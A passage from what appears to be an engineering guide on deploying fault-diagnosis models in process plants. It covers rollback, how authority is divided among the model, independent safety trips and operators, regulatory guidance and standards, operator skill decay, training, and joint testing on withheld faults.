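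Shadow running also can't show how people will respond to the new model, because they don't see its answers. A plant might therefore release it on one line or one shift first.

Rollback means returning to the previous model if the new one causes trouble. The plant therefore has to keep the old model, along with its thresholds and the software that prepares its data. Engineers should decide in advance what triggers a rollback, such as a missed known fault or twice the usual number of alerts for three days. They should also practise it once, since an untested backup may not work.

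Models that adapt at run time need dated copies, because they have no single previous version. If an engineer discovers that a model has been learning a slow fault for 24 days, last week's copy has learned it too. Engineers can use the "time affected" field in the work order to find a copy from before the fault began. The plant should also record which labels were used to train each version, so that if someone later finds that cases labelled "worn pump" were really blocked lines, engineers know which models to retrain.

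## Deciding what the model, the safety system and people may each do

The people who run a plant have to decide whether to use a model only for suggestions or let it operate valves. They have to decide this before the next novel fault, because there may be no time to discuss it once the fault has begun. They also have to decide what the safety system does without human approval. A safety system is protective equipment, separate from normal control, that brings the plant to a safe state.

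### Five arrangements

In the earlier example, debris blocked a reactor's cooling-water line and the model misclassified the blockage as a worn pump. Suppose its standard response to a worn pump is to switch to the standby pump. Switching pumps doesn't clear the line, so the reactor keeps heating. What happens next depends on what the model is allowed to do.

| Arrangement | What happens at the reactor | Main weakness |
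|---|---|---|
| Advises only | The operator reads "worn pump" and decides what to do | The operator may believe it, or act too late |
| Acts after approval | The model waits for permission to switch pumps | If nobody answers, nothing happens |
| Acts unless vetoed | The model switches pumps after 60 seconds unless the operator objects | If nobody answers, the wrong action goes ahead |
| Acts alone within fixed limits | The model switches pumps at once and may cut the feed by up to 10 per cent | The limits restrict the model's actions, not the fault |
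| Stops and calls a person | The model cuts the feed, keeps the cooling on and alerts the operator | It works only if the model detects that the readings are unfamiliar |

The first four arrangements use the model's diagnosis, so a wrong diagnosis can cause a wrong action or waste time. The last needs only detection, so the model can stop the reactor without identifying the fault, as long as its novelty score is high enough. If the score stays low, the model will treat the blockage as ordinary pump wear.

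If the operator is busy with another alarm and doesn't respond, an action that requires approval doesn't happen, while an action that the operator can only veto goes ahead. Choosing between approval and veto therefore mostly means deciding whether the action should go ahead when nobody responds.

### Sensing, diagnosis, decision and action

A plant doesn't have to give the whole job to either the model or a person. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide it into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each stage fully, partly or not at all. For the reactor, three possible combinations are:

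| Stage | Repair assistant | Stop on a high novelty score | High-temperature trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Plant sensors and technician | Plant sensors | Its own thermometer |
| Diagnosis | Model suggests, technician decides | A person, after the stop | None |
| Decision | Technician | Model | Fixed temperature limit |
| Action | Technician | Control system | Its own valve |

A trip is an automatic protective action, such as cutting the feed when the temperature passes a limit. It needs no diagnosis, so it works the same way whether the reactor is overheating because of debris, a worn pump or a cause nobody has thought of. A novel fault mainly disrupts diagnosis, so a plant can leave that stage to people and automate the stages before and after it.

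Parasuraman and colleagues recommend judging a design first by how it affects people's performance, and then by its reliability and the consequences of wrong actions. Automation changes the work left to people. For example, if software hides readings it classifies as unimportant, the technician still diagnoses the fault but has to do it without those readings.

The four stages are a useful checklist, but they may not predict how well a design will work. Jamieson and Skraaning, who have spent twenty years studying process control in realistic simulators, write that such models have been of little use in predicting performance. The evidence is hard to judge because they cite their own paper, which was still in preparation, but their claim is a good reason to try a design with operators before relying on it.

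### Jidoka, or stopping to call a person

Factories used the last of the five arrangements long before machine learning. Toyota calls it jidoka, which it translates loosely as "automation with a human touch", and traces it to the looms of Sakichi Toyoda, the founder of the Toyota Group. In 1896 he developed a power loom that stopped by itself when the weft, the crosswise thread, broke. The loom couldn't diagnose the break, but it stopped before weaving more faulty cloth.

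On a Toyota line, the sequence is:

1. A machine detects an abnormality in its own working, in the product or in the pace of work, and stops. A worker who notices one can pull a cord to stop the line.
2. A display board called an andon lights up to show that there is a problem.
3. The person in charge comes to deal with it.
4. People find the cause and change the process so that the problem doesn't return.

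Toyota UK's *Jidoka* calls the machine's part mechanical jidoka and the worker's part human jidoka. Since nobody has to watch a machine that stops itself, workers can spend their time on tasks that need skill and judgement. Toyota also expects people to do a job well by hand before they automate it, because they must know what an abnormality looks like to build a machine that detects it.

These descriptions are the company's own and don't include measurements of how well the method works. Copying the method with a learned model raises two difficulties, the first of which is false alerts. With the runs of false alerts assumed earlier, one model would stop a line 3.6 times a day, and at 20 minutes a stop, the plant would lose 72 minutes of production a day. Waiting for three high scores in a row would reduce the daily loss to 18 minutes but delay every stop by two minutes.

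Stopping equipment isn't always safe. A stopped loom is harmless, but a reactor can go on producing heat after its pumps and stirrer stop. Stopping a reactor therefore has to mean cutting the feed while keeping the cooling and stirring on. Engineers should define the safe state for each piece of equipment before they let a model trigger that state.

### Choosing an arrangement

A plant should decide what the model, the safety system and people may each do separately for each action the model might take, since switching a pump and dumping a batch carry very different risks. The decision depends on how soon harm would occur, how severe it would be, whether the action can be reversed, and how likely a person is to be right.

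#### Time to harm

Approval by a person can prevent harm only if

time to notice + diagnose + act + time for the action to take effect < time to harm

Suppose the reactor is 12 °C below a dangerous limit and warming by 3 °C a minute, so it will reach the limit in 4 minutes. An operator typically needs 7 minutes to notice the alarm and diagnose the fault, and by then the reactor will be 9 °C above the limit. Requiring the operator's approval can't keep the reactor below the limit, however good the operator's judgement is. Advice from the model would help only if it saved more than 3 minutes.

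An independent automatic trip has to provide the protection. Suppose the trip cuts the feed and opens a separate cooling supply, and the temperature rises for one more minute before it levels off. The trip must act at least 3 °C below the limit. If it is set 5 °C below, it will act after 2 minutes 20 seconds and the temperature will peak 2 °C below the limit, which leaves a 2 °C margin for sensor error.

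The trip needs its own thermometer, logic and valve, and the model must not be able to change the trip's limit. Otherwise the same error can defeat both the model and the trip. For example, a model that wrongly classifies the thermometer as faulty could switch off the protection just when the reactor needs it. The extra cooling must also bypass the blocked line.

Giving an operator more time doesn't automatically make them a reliable safeguard, because response times vary. Suppose half of all responses take longer than 7 minutes and one in six takes longer than 11.5 minutes. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 24 per cent will take longer than 10 minutes. The plant would have to allow about 16 minutes to give the operator enough time in 95 per cent of cases. Response times for a novel fault probably vary even more, and the plant has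 no record of them.

#### The chance that a person is right

An operator can also respond in time but do the wrong thing. If 76 per cent of responses come within 10 minutes and 80 per cent of those are correct, the operator prevents harm in 61 per cent of cases. A trip that fails once in a hundred demands prevents harm in 99 per cent of cases.

Using both the operator and the trip is better still. If their failures are independent, harm occurs in 0.39 × 0.01, or 0.39 per cent, of cases. But if half of the trip's failures come from false readings on a thermometer that the operator also relies on, and these make both fail, the combined failure rate is about 0.7 per cent. Giving the operator a separate thermometer would remove most of that difference.

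#### Severity and reversibility

If harm is severe but there is time to respond, the plant still has to choose what happens when nobody answers. Let q be the chance that an action is needed, H the cost of failing to take it when it is needed, and A the cost of taking it when it isn't. With no answer from the operator, the expected costs are

approval required: q × H

action unless vetoed: (1 − q) × A

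Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the reactor is in real trouble, which would cost 500,000 if nobody acted. Cutting the feed for an hour would cost 5,000 in lost production. If the operator doesn't answer, waiting for approval would cost 50,000 on average. Cutting the feed without an answer would waste only 4,500 on average, because there is a 90 per cent chance that the cut is unnecessary, so the model should cut the feed unless the operator objects. Dumping the batch into an emergency tank would destroy a product worth 200,000. Doing so without an answer would waste 180,000 on average, which is more than the cost of waiting, so the model should wait for approval.

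These calculations are suitable for equipment damage and lost production. If people could be hurt, the plant should first install a suitable trip, then use the calculations only to choose what the model does before the trip acts.

A reversible action can also give people time. If the model cuts the feed at once and this slows the warming from 3 °C a minute to 0.5 °C a minute, the reactor takes 24 minutes to reach its limit instead of 4. An operator who would certainly have been too late now has enough time to diagnose the fault in most cases, and the trip is still in place if the diagnosis takes too long.

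The results can be summarised as follows:

| Situation | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|
| Severe harm before a person can respond | Independent trip; the model may also stop the plant earlier |
| Severe harm, enough time, action hard to reverse | Model acts after approval, with a trip behind it |
| Harm likely if nobody answers, action cheap and reversible | Model acts unless vetoed, or stops and calls a person |
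| Minor harm, familiar conditions, reversible action | Model acts alone within fixed limits |
| Unknown cause, no urgent danger | Model advises only |

The plant should repeat this exercise when conditions change. A hotter product may start only 6 °C below the limit, which halves the time available.

### Should a person always make the final decision?

There are good reasons to leave the final decision to people. A model's tested accuracy doesn't apply to a novel fault, while a person can check the production schedule, listen to the pump or call a similar plant. A person may also recognise a danger for which no trip exists, since designers build safety systems to protect only against the hazards they have listed. Someone also has to be accountable for the decision, and a model can't be.

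The case against giving people the final decision is that they may be too slow or may misunderstand the situation. Their decision is a weak safeguard if it can cancel a stronger one. The operators at Three Mile Island cut back an emergency water supply that had started automatically, and the President's Commission concluded that the accident would have been fairly insignificant if they had left it on. In experiments, people checking an accurate model have also overruled many of its correct answers.

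Much of this disagreement goes away if authority depends on whether an action moves the plant towards its safe state or away from it. The model, the safety system and any worker should each be able to move the plant towards that state without permission. Only a named person should be able to restart the plant, raise a limit or switch off a protection, because these decisions need knowledge of the plant. Restarting after an unexplained trip should also require a second person's agreement.

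This rule causes more needless stops, and it requires a state that really is safe. If a fan removes toxic gas from a building, stopping it is dangerous. The plant should have a backup for the fan, and a model that detects something unfamiliar should call a person while the fan keeps running.

### The joint guidance on AI in operational technology

Government agencies have reached similar conclusions. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the United States' Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate, jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

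The agencies write that "AI such as LLMs" (large language models) "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions by itself and can invent plausible but false information. The warning seems to extend beyond language models, given the words "such as", but the agencies don't say how far.

They allow for machine learning near the equipment, noting that some modern local controllers already run small, pre-trained models for tasks such as detecting anomalies and maintaining a known safe state. Language models, by contrast, typically run on business networks and use data exported from the plant. A plant could follow this division by letting a language model summarise maintenance records for a technician but not connecting it to the valves.

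For systems that control equipment directly, the agencies recommend several safeguards:

- Limit active control by AI without a person involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.
- Where AI changes the control logic, add points at which a person must step in, triggered by safety thresholds, other sensors or a change in the plant's state.
- Set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control.
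- Add the AI system's own ways of failing to the plant's safety and incident procedures, including how to bypass or replace it.

The first of these needs to be used with the time-to-harm calculation. The agencies recognise that problems can develop faster than operators can respond, but they don't specify how much time a person needs. A plant could involve a person in every decision and still have no protection against a fault that causes harm in 4 minutes.

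Returning to conventional control isn't necessarily safe either. If a novelty score triggers a switch to an ordinary temperature controller, the controller will open the cooling valve fully, but the blocked reactor will still heat up. The trip is still needed to protect against the fault, because the fallback only protects against the model's mistakes.

The guidance is voluntary. The agencies state that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective equipment working correctly, but they don't assign that responsibility to a particular job in the plant.

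### Standards for safety systems

Standards define more exactly what a safety system must achieve. IEC 61508 covers functional safety in general, and IEC 61511 applies it to process plants. Both grade a protective function by how rarely it fails when needed. At the second of four levels, for example, a trip that seldom has to act may fail in fewer than 1 in 100 demands on average.

Engineers could hardly demonstrate this for a learned model facing novel faults. As calculated earlier, showing a miss rate below 1 per cent takes 299 examples without a miss, and a novel fault has no past examples. A temperature trip avoids the problem because engineers can test the thermometer, logic and valve without knowing what will overheat the reactor.

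The main international document on AI in this field is ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI, and AI used to develop safety functions. The second case fits the reactor, where a conventional trip limits the harm a model can do. The document is a technical report, so it offers information and methods but no requirements that a plant could certify against.

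CISA and its partners say that current AI standards mostly suit ordinary computing, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards critical infrastructure requires. They recommend three documents from the European standards body ETSI, all about cybersecurity. Following them could make it harder for an attacker to tamper with a model, but wouldn't show that the model responds safely to a blocked pipe.

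Engineers usually justify a safety-critical design in a safety case, a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in its intended conditions. Hodge and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unfamiliar input that affect this argument differently. In the first, an approved product is missing from the training data, which makes the model unreliable but leaves the plant's other protections valid. In the second, the plant receives a raw material that nobody assessed, so the plant is operating outside the conditions for which engineers judged the whole system safe.

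In the first case, taking authority away from the model may be enough. In the second, the trip's limit may be wrong as well, so the plant should go to a safe state until engineers have checked it. A process engineer with a list of approved products and materials can often tell the two apart.

### What European law covers

The European Union regulates some of these systems under its AI Act and some under its Machinery Regulation. Which rules apply depends largely on whether the model performs a safety function. A camera that stops a robot when someone comes too close performs one, but a camera that sorts scratched parts normally doesn't.

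Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for overreliance, override outputs and stop the systems safely. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action, so it leaves room for an automatic trip. Even when a system has a stop button, people may not be able to reach it in time.

The dates changed when an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law also moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. According to the law's recitals, AI in Section B products is, for most purposes, subject to the rules for its sector and not directly to the AI Act.

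| System | Main rules | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component in a machine, such as a camera that detects people | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027; added AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk safety component in a Section A product, such as pressure equipment | AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| Safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water | AI Act, Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
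| Defect sorting or repair advice with no safety function | Normally neither set of high-risk rules | None |

The second row applies only if the product legislation requires a third-party conformity assessment, an outside check that the product meets the rules. Manufacturers may still be able to rely on recognised standards where that legislation offers the choice. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms the 2028 date for Section A. For the third row, FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight and automatic logging among the duties that now start in December 2027.

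EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive and covers software and autonomous systems as well as mechanical parts. Its general health and safety requirements apply from January 2027, before the AI-specific requirements do. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the European Commission must add the AI-specific requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation (not Annex III of the AI Act). They must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight.

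Until then, manufacturers can use recognised AI Act standards to show that a machine's high-risk AI complies. However, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one of the standards for high-risk systems has been published. That standard covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, so it gives little help with deciding how a machine should respond to an unfamiliar input.

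A factory that uses a model only for inspection or maintenance advice may therefore fall outside all these high-risk rules. It still has its ordinary duties to protect workers, and bad advice can cause an accident, so the time-to-harm method is worth using even where the law doesn't require it.

### How a sound arrangement fails in practice

Human approval can become a formality. Suppose an operator with other work has to approve or reject 90 of a model's proposed actions in a nine-hour shift, or one every six minutes, and 89 of them are reasonable. The operator will soon approve them without checking, and will probably approve the unreasonable one too. The model then in effect "acts alone" after a short delay, although the plant's documents still describe a human decision.

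Reducing the number of approval requests usually helps more than telling operators to concentrate. The model can make small, reversible changes within fixed limits and need an operator's approval only for actions that are hard to undo. For those, the screen can require the operator to enter a reading from a sensor the model didn't use. This takes longer than clicking "yes", so it suits only decisions that aren't urgent.

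Operators can also be held responsible for decisions they lacked the information to make well. A plant may hold the night operator accountable for accepting a wrong recommendation, even though the screen showed only the recommendation and the operator couldn't have known that the supplier had changed the model the day before. The person who changed the model or chose the alarm threshold had more influence over the outcome.

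CISA and its partners suggest contract terms that would reduce this problem by requiring suppliers to explain which AI functions a product contains, disclose signs that it can give improper advice, and let the plant switch those functions off under agreed conditions. The agencies also recommend logging the AI system's inputs and outputs under a separate identity from people and other machines. Investigators can then tell whether the model or the operator closed a valve. Operators need the important parts of this information during the shift as well as after an accident.

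Penalizing workers for stopping the line can defeat any arrangement that relies on them to stop it. Suppose one alert in 14 is true, as under the five-in-a-row rule described earlier. A stop costs 2,000 and a missed fault costs 100,000. Stopping for all 14 alerts costs 28,000 and prevents a loss of 100,000, so the plant saves 72,000. But the worker who stops the line is wrong 13 times out of 14. If the plant counts those stops against the worker, it becomes sensible for the worker to ignore the alerts, even though this costs the plant more than stopping for them.

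Managers should therefore judge a stop by what the worker knew at the time, and record its cost against the equipment or the model that raised the alert. The same pressure affects restarts. A shift manager whose bonus depends on output has a reason to accept the first plausible explanation, so the second person who agrees to a restart should not have such a bonus.

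## Keeping people able to diagnose, and testing the whole arrangement

A plant that refers unfamiliar cases to people needs people who can still diagnose them. That ability depends on practice, and a good model takes much of the practice away. If a plant has 100 faults a year and the model handles 95, five technicians sharing the rest get one each.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in process plants long before they used learned models. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

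1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. Operators keep what is left, which is mostly watching the automation and taking over when something goes wrong.
2. Taking over is skilled work. The operator has to steady the process by hand and also find out what is wrong with it.
3. Both skills fade without use. An operator who has only watched for a long time may overcorrect and set the process swinging, and then can't easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from the corrections.
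4. The operator also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators of manually run plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it.
5. Takeovers happen when the process is already behaving oddly, so the operator needs more skill than usual and has less.

The most reliable automation may therefore need the largest training budget, which is the last of her ironies.

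Researchers now call the fourth step the out-of-the-loop problem. It differs from skill decay because even a well-practised operator can lose track of a plant within one quiet shift. Training can restore a faded skill, but an operator who has lost track of the plant needs good displays and some time.

Monitoring an automated system doesn't keep people ready to diagnose its failures. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log is a weak remedy, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it until they no longer can.

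Bainbridge also reports a concern that automated plants relied on operators who had learned to run them by hand, a skill that later operators wouldn't have. A plant that installs a diagnostic model today similarly relies on technicians who learned to find faults without it, so a successful first year is weak evidence that their successors will manage as well.

Her paper relies mostly on reasoning and reports few measurements, and the automation she had in mind followed fixed rules. A diagnostic model goes further by taking over some of the thinking that step 2 leaves to the operator.

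### What the evidence shows

#### Experiments on taking over

A 2014 meta-analysis, which Jamieson and Skraaning discuss, combined 18 experiments comparing lower and higher degrees of automation. It used rank correlations, where 1 means that more automation always went with better performance and −1 means that it always went with worse. The average correlation was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 after it broke down and people had to take over. In experiments that compared automation supporting people's understanding with automation that also helped choose the action, the average after a breakdown was −0.90.

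This fits Bainbridge's argument, and it suggests leaving some choice of action to people. But the −0.90 comes from a comparison across at most six experiments, made after the main analysis. Ranks also don't measure how much worse people did. Most participants were students, and the few experts worked on aviation tasks such as air traffic control.

The automation in these experiments also broke down completely, whereas a classifier facing a novel fault keeps giving high-confidence predictions. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about predicting performance in complex systems apply here too.

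#### Process control

The closest evidence to plant work comes from *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023), a Chemical Processing interview with Dave Strobhar, founder of the Center for Operator Performance. Advanced process control is software that continuously adjusts the plant's controllers, much as an experienced operator would. The centre commissioned James Henry of Lamar University to measure how it affects operators' skill.

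Henry spent about three weeks training engineering students to run a debutaniser, a column that separates butane and lighter substances from heavier ones. The students then let the software run it. They had lost about 10 per cent of their skill after one week. After two weeks, their accuracy had fallen from about 60 to 30 per cent, and it stayed there however long the software ran.

Strobhar expects real operators to do better than the students but show the same pattern. That may be too pessimistic, since a skill learned in three weeks could fade faster than one used for twenty years. Also, the students were controlling the column, not diagnosing it.

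#### Medicine

The best-known field evidence comes from medicine, and its findings conflict. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced software that marks growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without the software, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

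The patients differed between the two periods, although the decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, and that the number of adenomas per examination didn't fall significantly. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that seasonal changes could also explain the result.

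A Norwegian trial with 13 doctors and 5,013 examinations found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) compared each doctor's results before using similar software and after giving it up. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before and 27.2 per cent after. A moderate loss is still possible, because the 95 per cent range includes a fall to about 23 per cent.

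Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped altogether and may have readjusted. The Polish study also counted small growths, which are easier to overlook. Most plants would resemble the Polish clinics, with a model that is usually on but occasionally unavailable or wrong.

#### Learning with AI

The evidence that AI assistance can keep people from acquiring a skill is somewhat stronger than the evidence that it makes them lose one. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports randomised experiments in which software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 52 engineers took part, and those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on a later quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the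 others. Those with the assistant did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the part of the quiz most like fault diagnosis.

Relying on AI may also make people less persistent. The Decoder reports experiments by Liu and colleagues in which people who had used AI on maths and reading problems, and then lost access to it, solved fewer problems and skipped more than people who had never had it. Persistence matters in diagnosis because a technician facing an unfamiliar fault has to keep going after the first few ideas fail.

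None of these findings comes from technicians diagnosing faults in a working factory. Together they justify taking precautions and measuring the skill of a plant's own technicians, but the plant can't use them to predict how fast that skill will fade.

### Practice that prepares people for the unfamiliar

#### Unannounced faults in a simulator

Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so Bainbridge proposes simulating rare events that the trainer knows and the trainee doesn't, and teaching general strategies instead of a response to each event. She adds that practice in recognising faults isn't enough to prepare people for unknown ones. In a training experiment by Duncan and Gray, people who had practised search rules did best on new faults, which supports her view.

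The instructor therefore shouldn't tell trainees what the fault is, or even that there is one. Some sessions should contain only a harmless product change or a failed sensor. Otherwise trainees learn to expect a broken pump in every session, and never practise deciding whether anything is wrong.

The simulator needn't be expensive. Shepherd (1992) argues that it should imitate the task but need not look like the control room. Bainbridge agrees that a very simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one. If a fault is recognizable by changes over time, trainees need a simulator whose readings change, not a static picture of the panel.

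Even short refreshers can help. In laboratory experiments on starting up a simulated process, people who practised again kept the skill. Those who only rehearsed the steps mentally or answered questions about them kept the knowledge but lost some of the skill. Ruhr University Bochum (2022), describing a review by its own researchers, reports that even watching a video can help, and that less experienced staff benefit more from practical exercises.

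There is also some field evidence from the chemical industry. *What should I do now?* (Vogel, Conein and colleagues, 2025) reports that 24 trainee technicians made fewer errors and reacted faster after a virtual-reality refresher on emergencies. In a second refresher, 45 people practised teamwork on the job. These studies are small, and handling a rehearsed emergency isn't the same as finding an unfamiliar cause.

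A plant should choose how often people practise by testing a few of them after one, three and six months, because results on skill loss vary widely. The debutaniser students had lost half their accuracy in two weeks, while beginners in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training* kept about three quarters of their gain in speed after a year.

#### Wrong advice

Training should also include cases where the model's advice is wrong. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis included training on a first failure of the automation, so they provide no estimate of how much it would help. The case for it is mostly common sense, because a person who has never seen the model confidently name the wrong fault has little reason to expect it.

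Practice with deliberately wrong advice should take place in a simulator. Bainbridge warns that if a plant makes its computer fail more often on purpose, operators will stop trusting it. Even in the simulator, most of the advice should be right, because a course that used only wrong advice would teach people to overrule everything. If 4 answers in 20 are wrong, for instance, the trainer can score both the wrong answers accepted and the right ones rejected. The trainer should also explain that the real model is wrong less often.

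#### Working without the machine

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift. Strobhar reports that some companies have switched off their advanced control for a week at a time, and calls this very expensive training. He thinks an hour per shift might work better but has no data. If advanced control earns 200 an hour, switching it off for one hour in every eight-hour shift costs about 219,000 a year.

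*Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes the same trade-off. Keeping a person involved who is less accurate than the machine lowers output now but builds the skill the plant needs when the machine fails. A plant that judges the practice only by this month's output therefore has a reason to stop it.

The plant gives up much less when people practise diagnosis than when they practise control. The software can hide the model's answer on one routine case in ten until the technician has entered a diagnosis. The technician can then check the diagnosis against the model's answer, so the plant loses a few minutes but no protection. Safety trips stay on during both kinds of practice.

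#### Rotation between operating and labelling

Operators can also take turns labelling cases for the model. No trial appears to have tested this, but Bainbridge's account of how people learn supports it. She argues that knowledge of a process develops only through use, with feedback on whether it worked. An operator who sees a strange curve on Monday and the debris from the pipe on Thursday gets that feedback, which shift workers often miss.

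Rotating staff through labelling also helps the labels. Shepherd observes that full-time instructors risk losing touch with the process, and the same is probably true of full-time labellers. But reading old recordings mostly trains recognition and can't replace practice in searching for a cause, so a plant should use it alongside the simulator.

### When experienced people leave

Many operators learned their work by shadowing a qualified operator for weeks or months, without a formal curriculum, until they could copy the key tasks. *The Capability-Demand Gap In US Refining and Petrochemical Console Operations* calls this "training by osmosis". The trainee sees only what happens in that time. If a fault occurs at random once every two years on average, a trainee who shadows for 12 weeks has an 11 per cent chance of seeing it.

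Writing can capture some of what expert operators know. SIOP's *Combating Worldwide Effects of Automation on Workforce Competency*, from a society of workplace psychologists, describes a programme in which expert console operators broke critical scenarios down into tasks. The analysis recorded knowledge the experts had never written down, and they used it to correct the operating procedures. The simulator's programmers also used the analysis as a guide, and the experts chose the variables for judging trainees.

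The method suits events the experts can foresee. Plant staff can also ask an experienced technician to work through old cases aloud, revealing the readings one at a time, and record what the technician would check next and which causes they would reject, since work orders usually leave out the rejected causes. Staff can put limits, important valve positions and links between distant parts of the plant into procedures or a causal graph.

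Timing and feel are much harder to capture. An operator may be unable to explain how far to open a valve or why a pump sounds wrong, so a newcomer has to practise with someone who can correct them. No one can teach the answer to a fault that nobody has seen. An expert approaches such a fault by reasoning from how the plant works, an ability that newcomers have to build by working through cases themselves.

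Software can hide the loss of expertise for a while. Strobhar notes that advanced control behaves like an experienced operator no matter who is on shift, so it partly makes up for the retirement of experienced operators. But new operators who rely on it entirely won't perform well when it switches off. Similarly, a diagnostic model trained on an expert's labels preserves only the answers the expert has already given.

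### A joint test on a withheld fault

Testing the model alone on withheld faults shows whether it warns people. Testing people alone shows whether they can diagnose. Neither shows what happens when a technician reads a confident wrong answer, and in the formaldehyde-plant experiments the advice was never wrong. A plant can find out by withholding one fault from both the model and the people:

1. Choose a fault that the simulator can reproduce and the participants are unlikely to have met. Remove it from the model's training data, from any documents a language model can read, and from practice sessions.
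2. Set every threshold before the test, using other data.
3. Mix the withheld fault with known faults, normal running and a harmless new operating condition. Don't tell participants which is which.
4. Run the model alone, some crews without it and other crews with it. Assign crews at random. The same crew can't do both, because the fault is new to them only once.
5. Ask participants afterwards whether they had seen the fault before.

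Five measurements cover most of what matters. Time to notice runs from the start of the fault until a person or the model reports an abnormality. Time to safe state ends when the plant can no longer cause harm. The results must include crews that never reach that point, because leaving them out would make the group's average look better than it should. The other three measurements are correct diagnoses, wrongful overrides (including rejections of a correct warning that the case is unfamiliar) and missed referrals, in which the model was wrong and gave no warning.

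**The numbers in this example are invented.** Twenty crews work without the model and 20 others work with it. Every crew handles ten known faults and one withheld fault, which does serious damage after 30 minutes. The model also handles the same 200 known and 20 withheld cases alone.

| Invented results | Known: model | Known: people | Known: both | Withheld: model | Withheld: people | Withheld: both |
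|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median minutes to notice | 1 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Median minutes to safe state | 3 | 14 | 8 | Not reached | 19 | 26 |
| Safe state within 30 minutes | 200 | 200 | 200 | 8 | 17 | 12 |
| Correct diagnoses | 180 | 150 | 188 | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| Wrongful overrides | – | – | 4 | – | – | 2 |
| Missed referrals | 6 | – | 6 | 12 | – | 12 |

Crews with the model diagnose 94 per cent of known faults correctly, more than the model or the people alone. They notice the withheld fault sooner than unaided crews but diagnose it less often, 6 times out of 20 compared with 11.

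A supplier could truthfully report that the pair was right in 194 of 220 cases, against 180 for the model and 161 for people. The worsening on the withheld fault does not show in that average because the fault makes up only an eleventh of the cases. A buyer should ask for separate results for the withheld fault and for the other cases.

The missed referrals show which part of the arrangement needs fixing. Suppose crews found the cause in 5 of the 8 runs where the model warned that the case was unfamiliar, but in only 1 of the 12 runs without a warning. Improving the novelty score, or hiding the fault name until the crew has written down its own diagnosis, would then do more good than telling crews to be more careful.

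#### Should the plant buy the model?

Whether the model is worth using depends on the cost of each mistake and how often novel faults occur. Suppose a plant has 100 known faults a year and each wrong diagnosis costs 2,000. The model reduces wrong diagnoses from 25 to 6 a year, which saves 38,000. But it also raises the share of novel faults that escalate from 15 to 40 per cent, and each escalation costs 500,000. With one novel fault every two years, the extra loss averages 62,500 a year, so the model costs more than it saves. It would save money overall only if novel faults occurred less often than about once every 3.3 years.

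If an independent trip works 99 times in 100 and each trip costs 20,000 in lost production, a crew's failure to reach a safe state costs 24,800 on average instead of 500,000. The extra loss falls to about 3,100 a year, so the model is now worth having. This kind of calculation is suitable only for equipment damage and lost production.

On these results, a manager should use the model for known faults, keep the trip, and not let the model's advice replace the crew's search when a case looks unfamiliar. The manager should then fix the warnings and test again with a different fault, since the first is no longer new to anyone.

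With only twenty runs per group, the difference between 11 and 6 correct diagnoses could easily be chance. A plant would need about 60 crews in each group to detect a difference of that size reliably, and few plants have that many. They can instead give each crew three different withheld faults, although crews may grow more suspicious after the first. The test also covers only faults that an engineer could imagine and simulate.

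The people-alone group is also worth testing every year, with a new fault of similar difficulty each time, to detect any loss of skill before an accident. If the group's results fall while the plant relies on the model, the plant is losing the skill it needs to diagnose novel faults.
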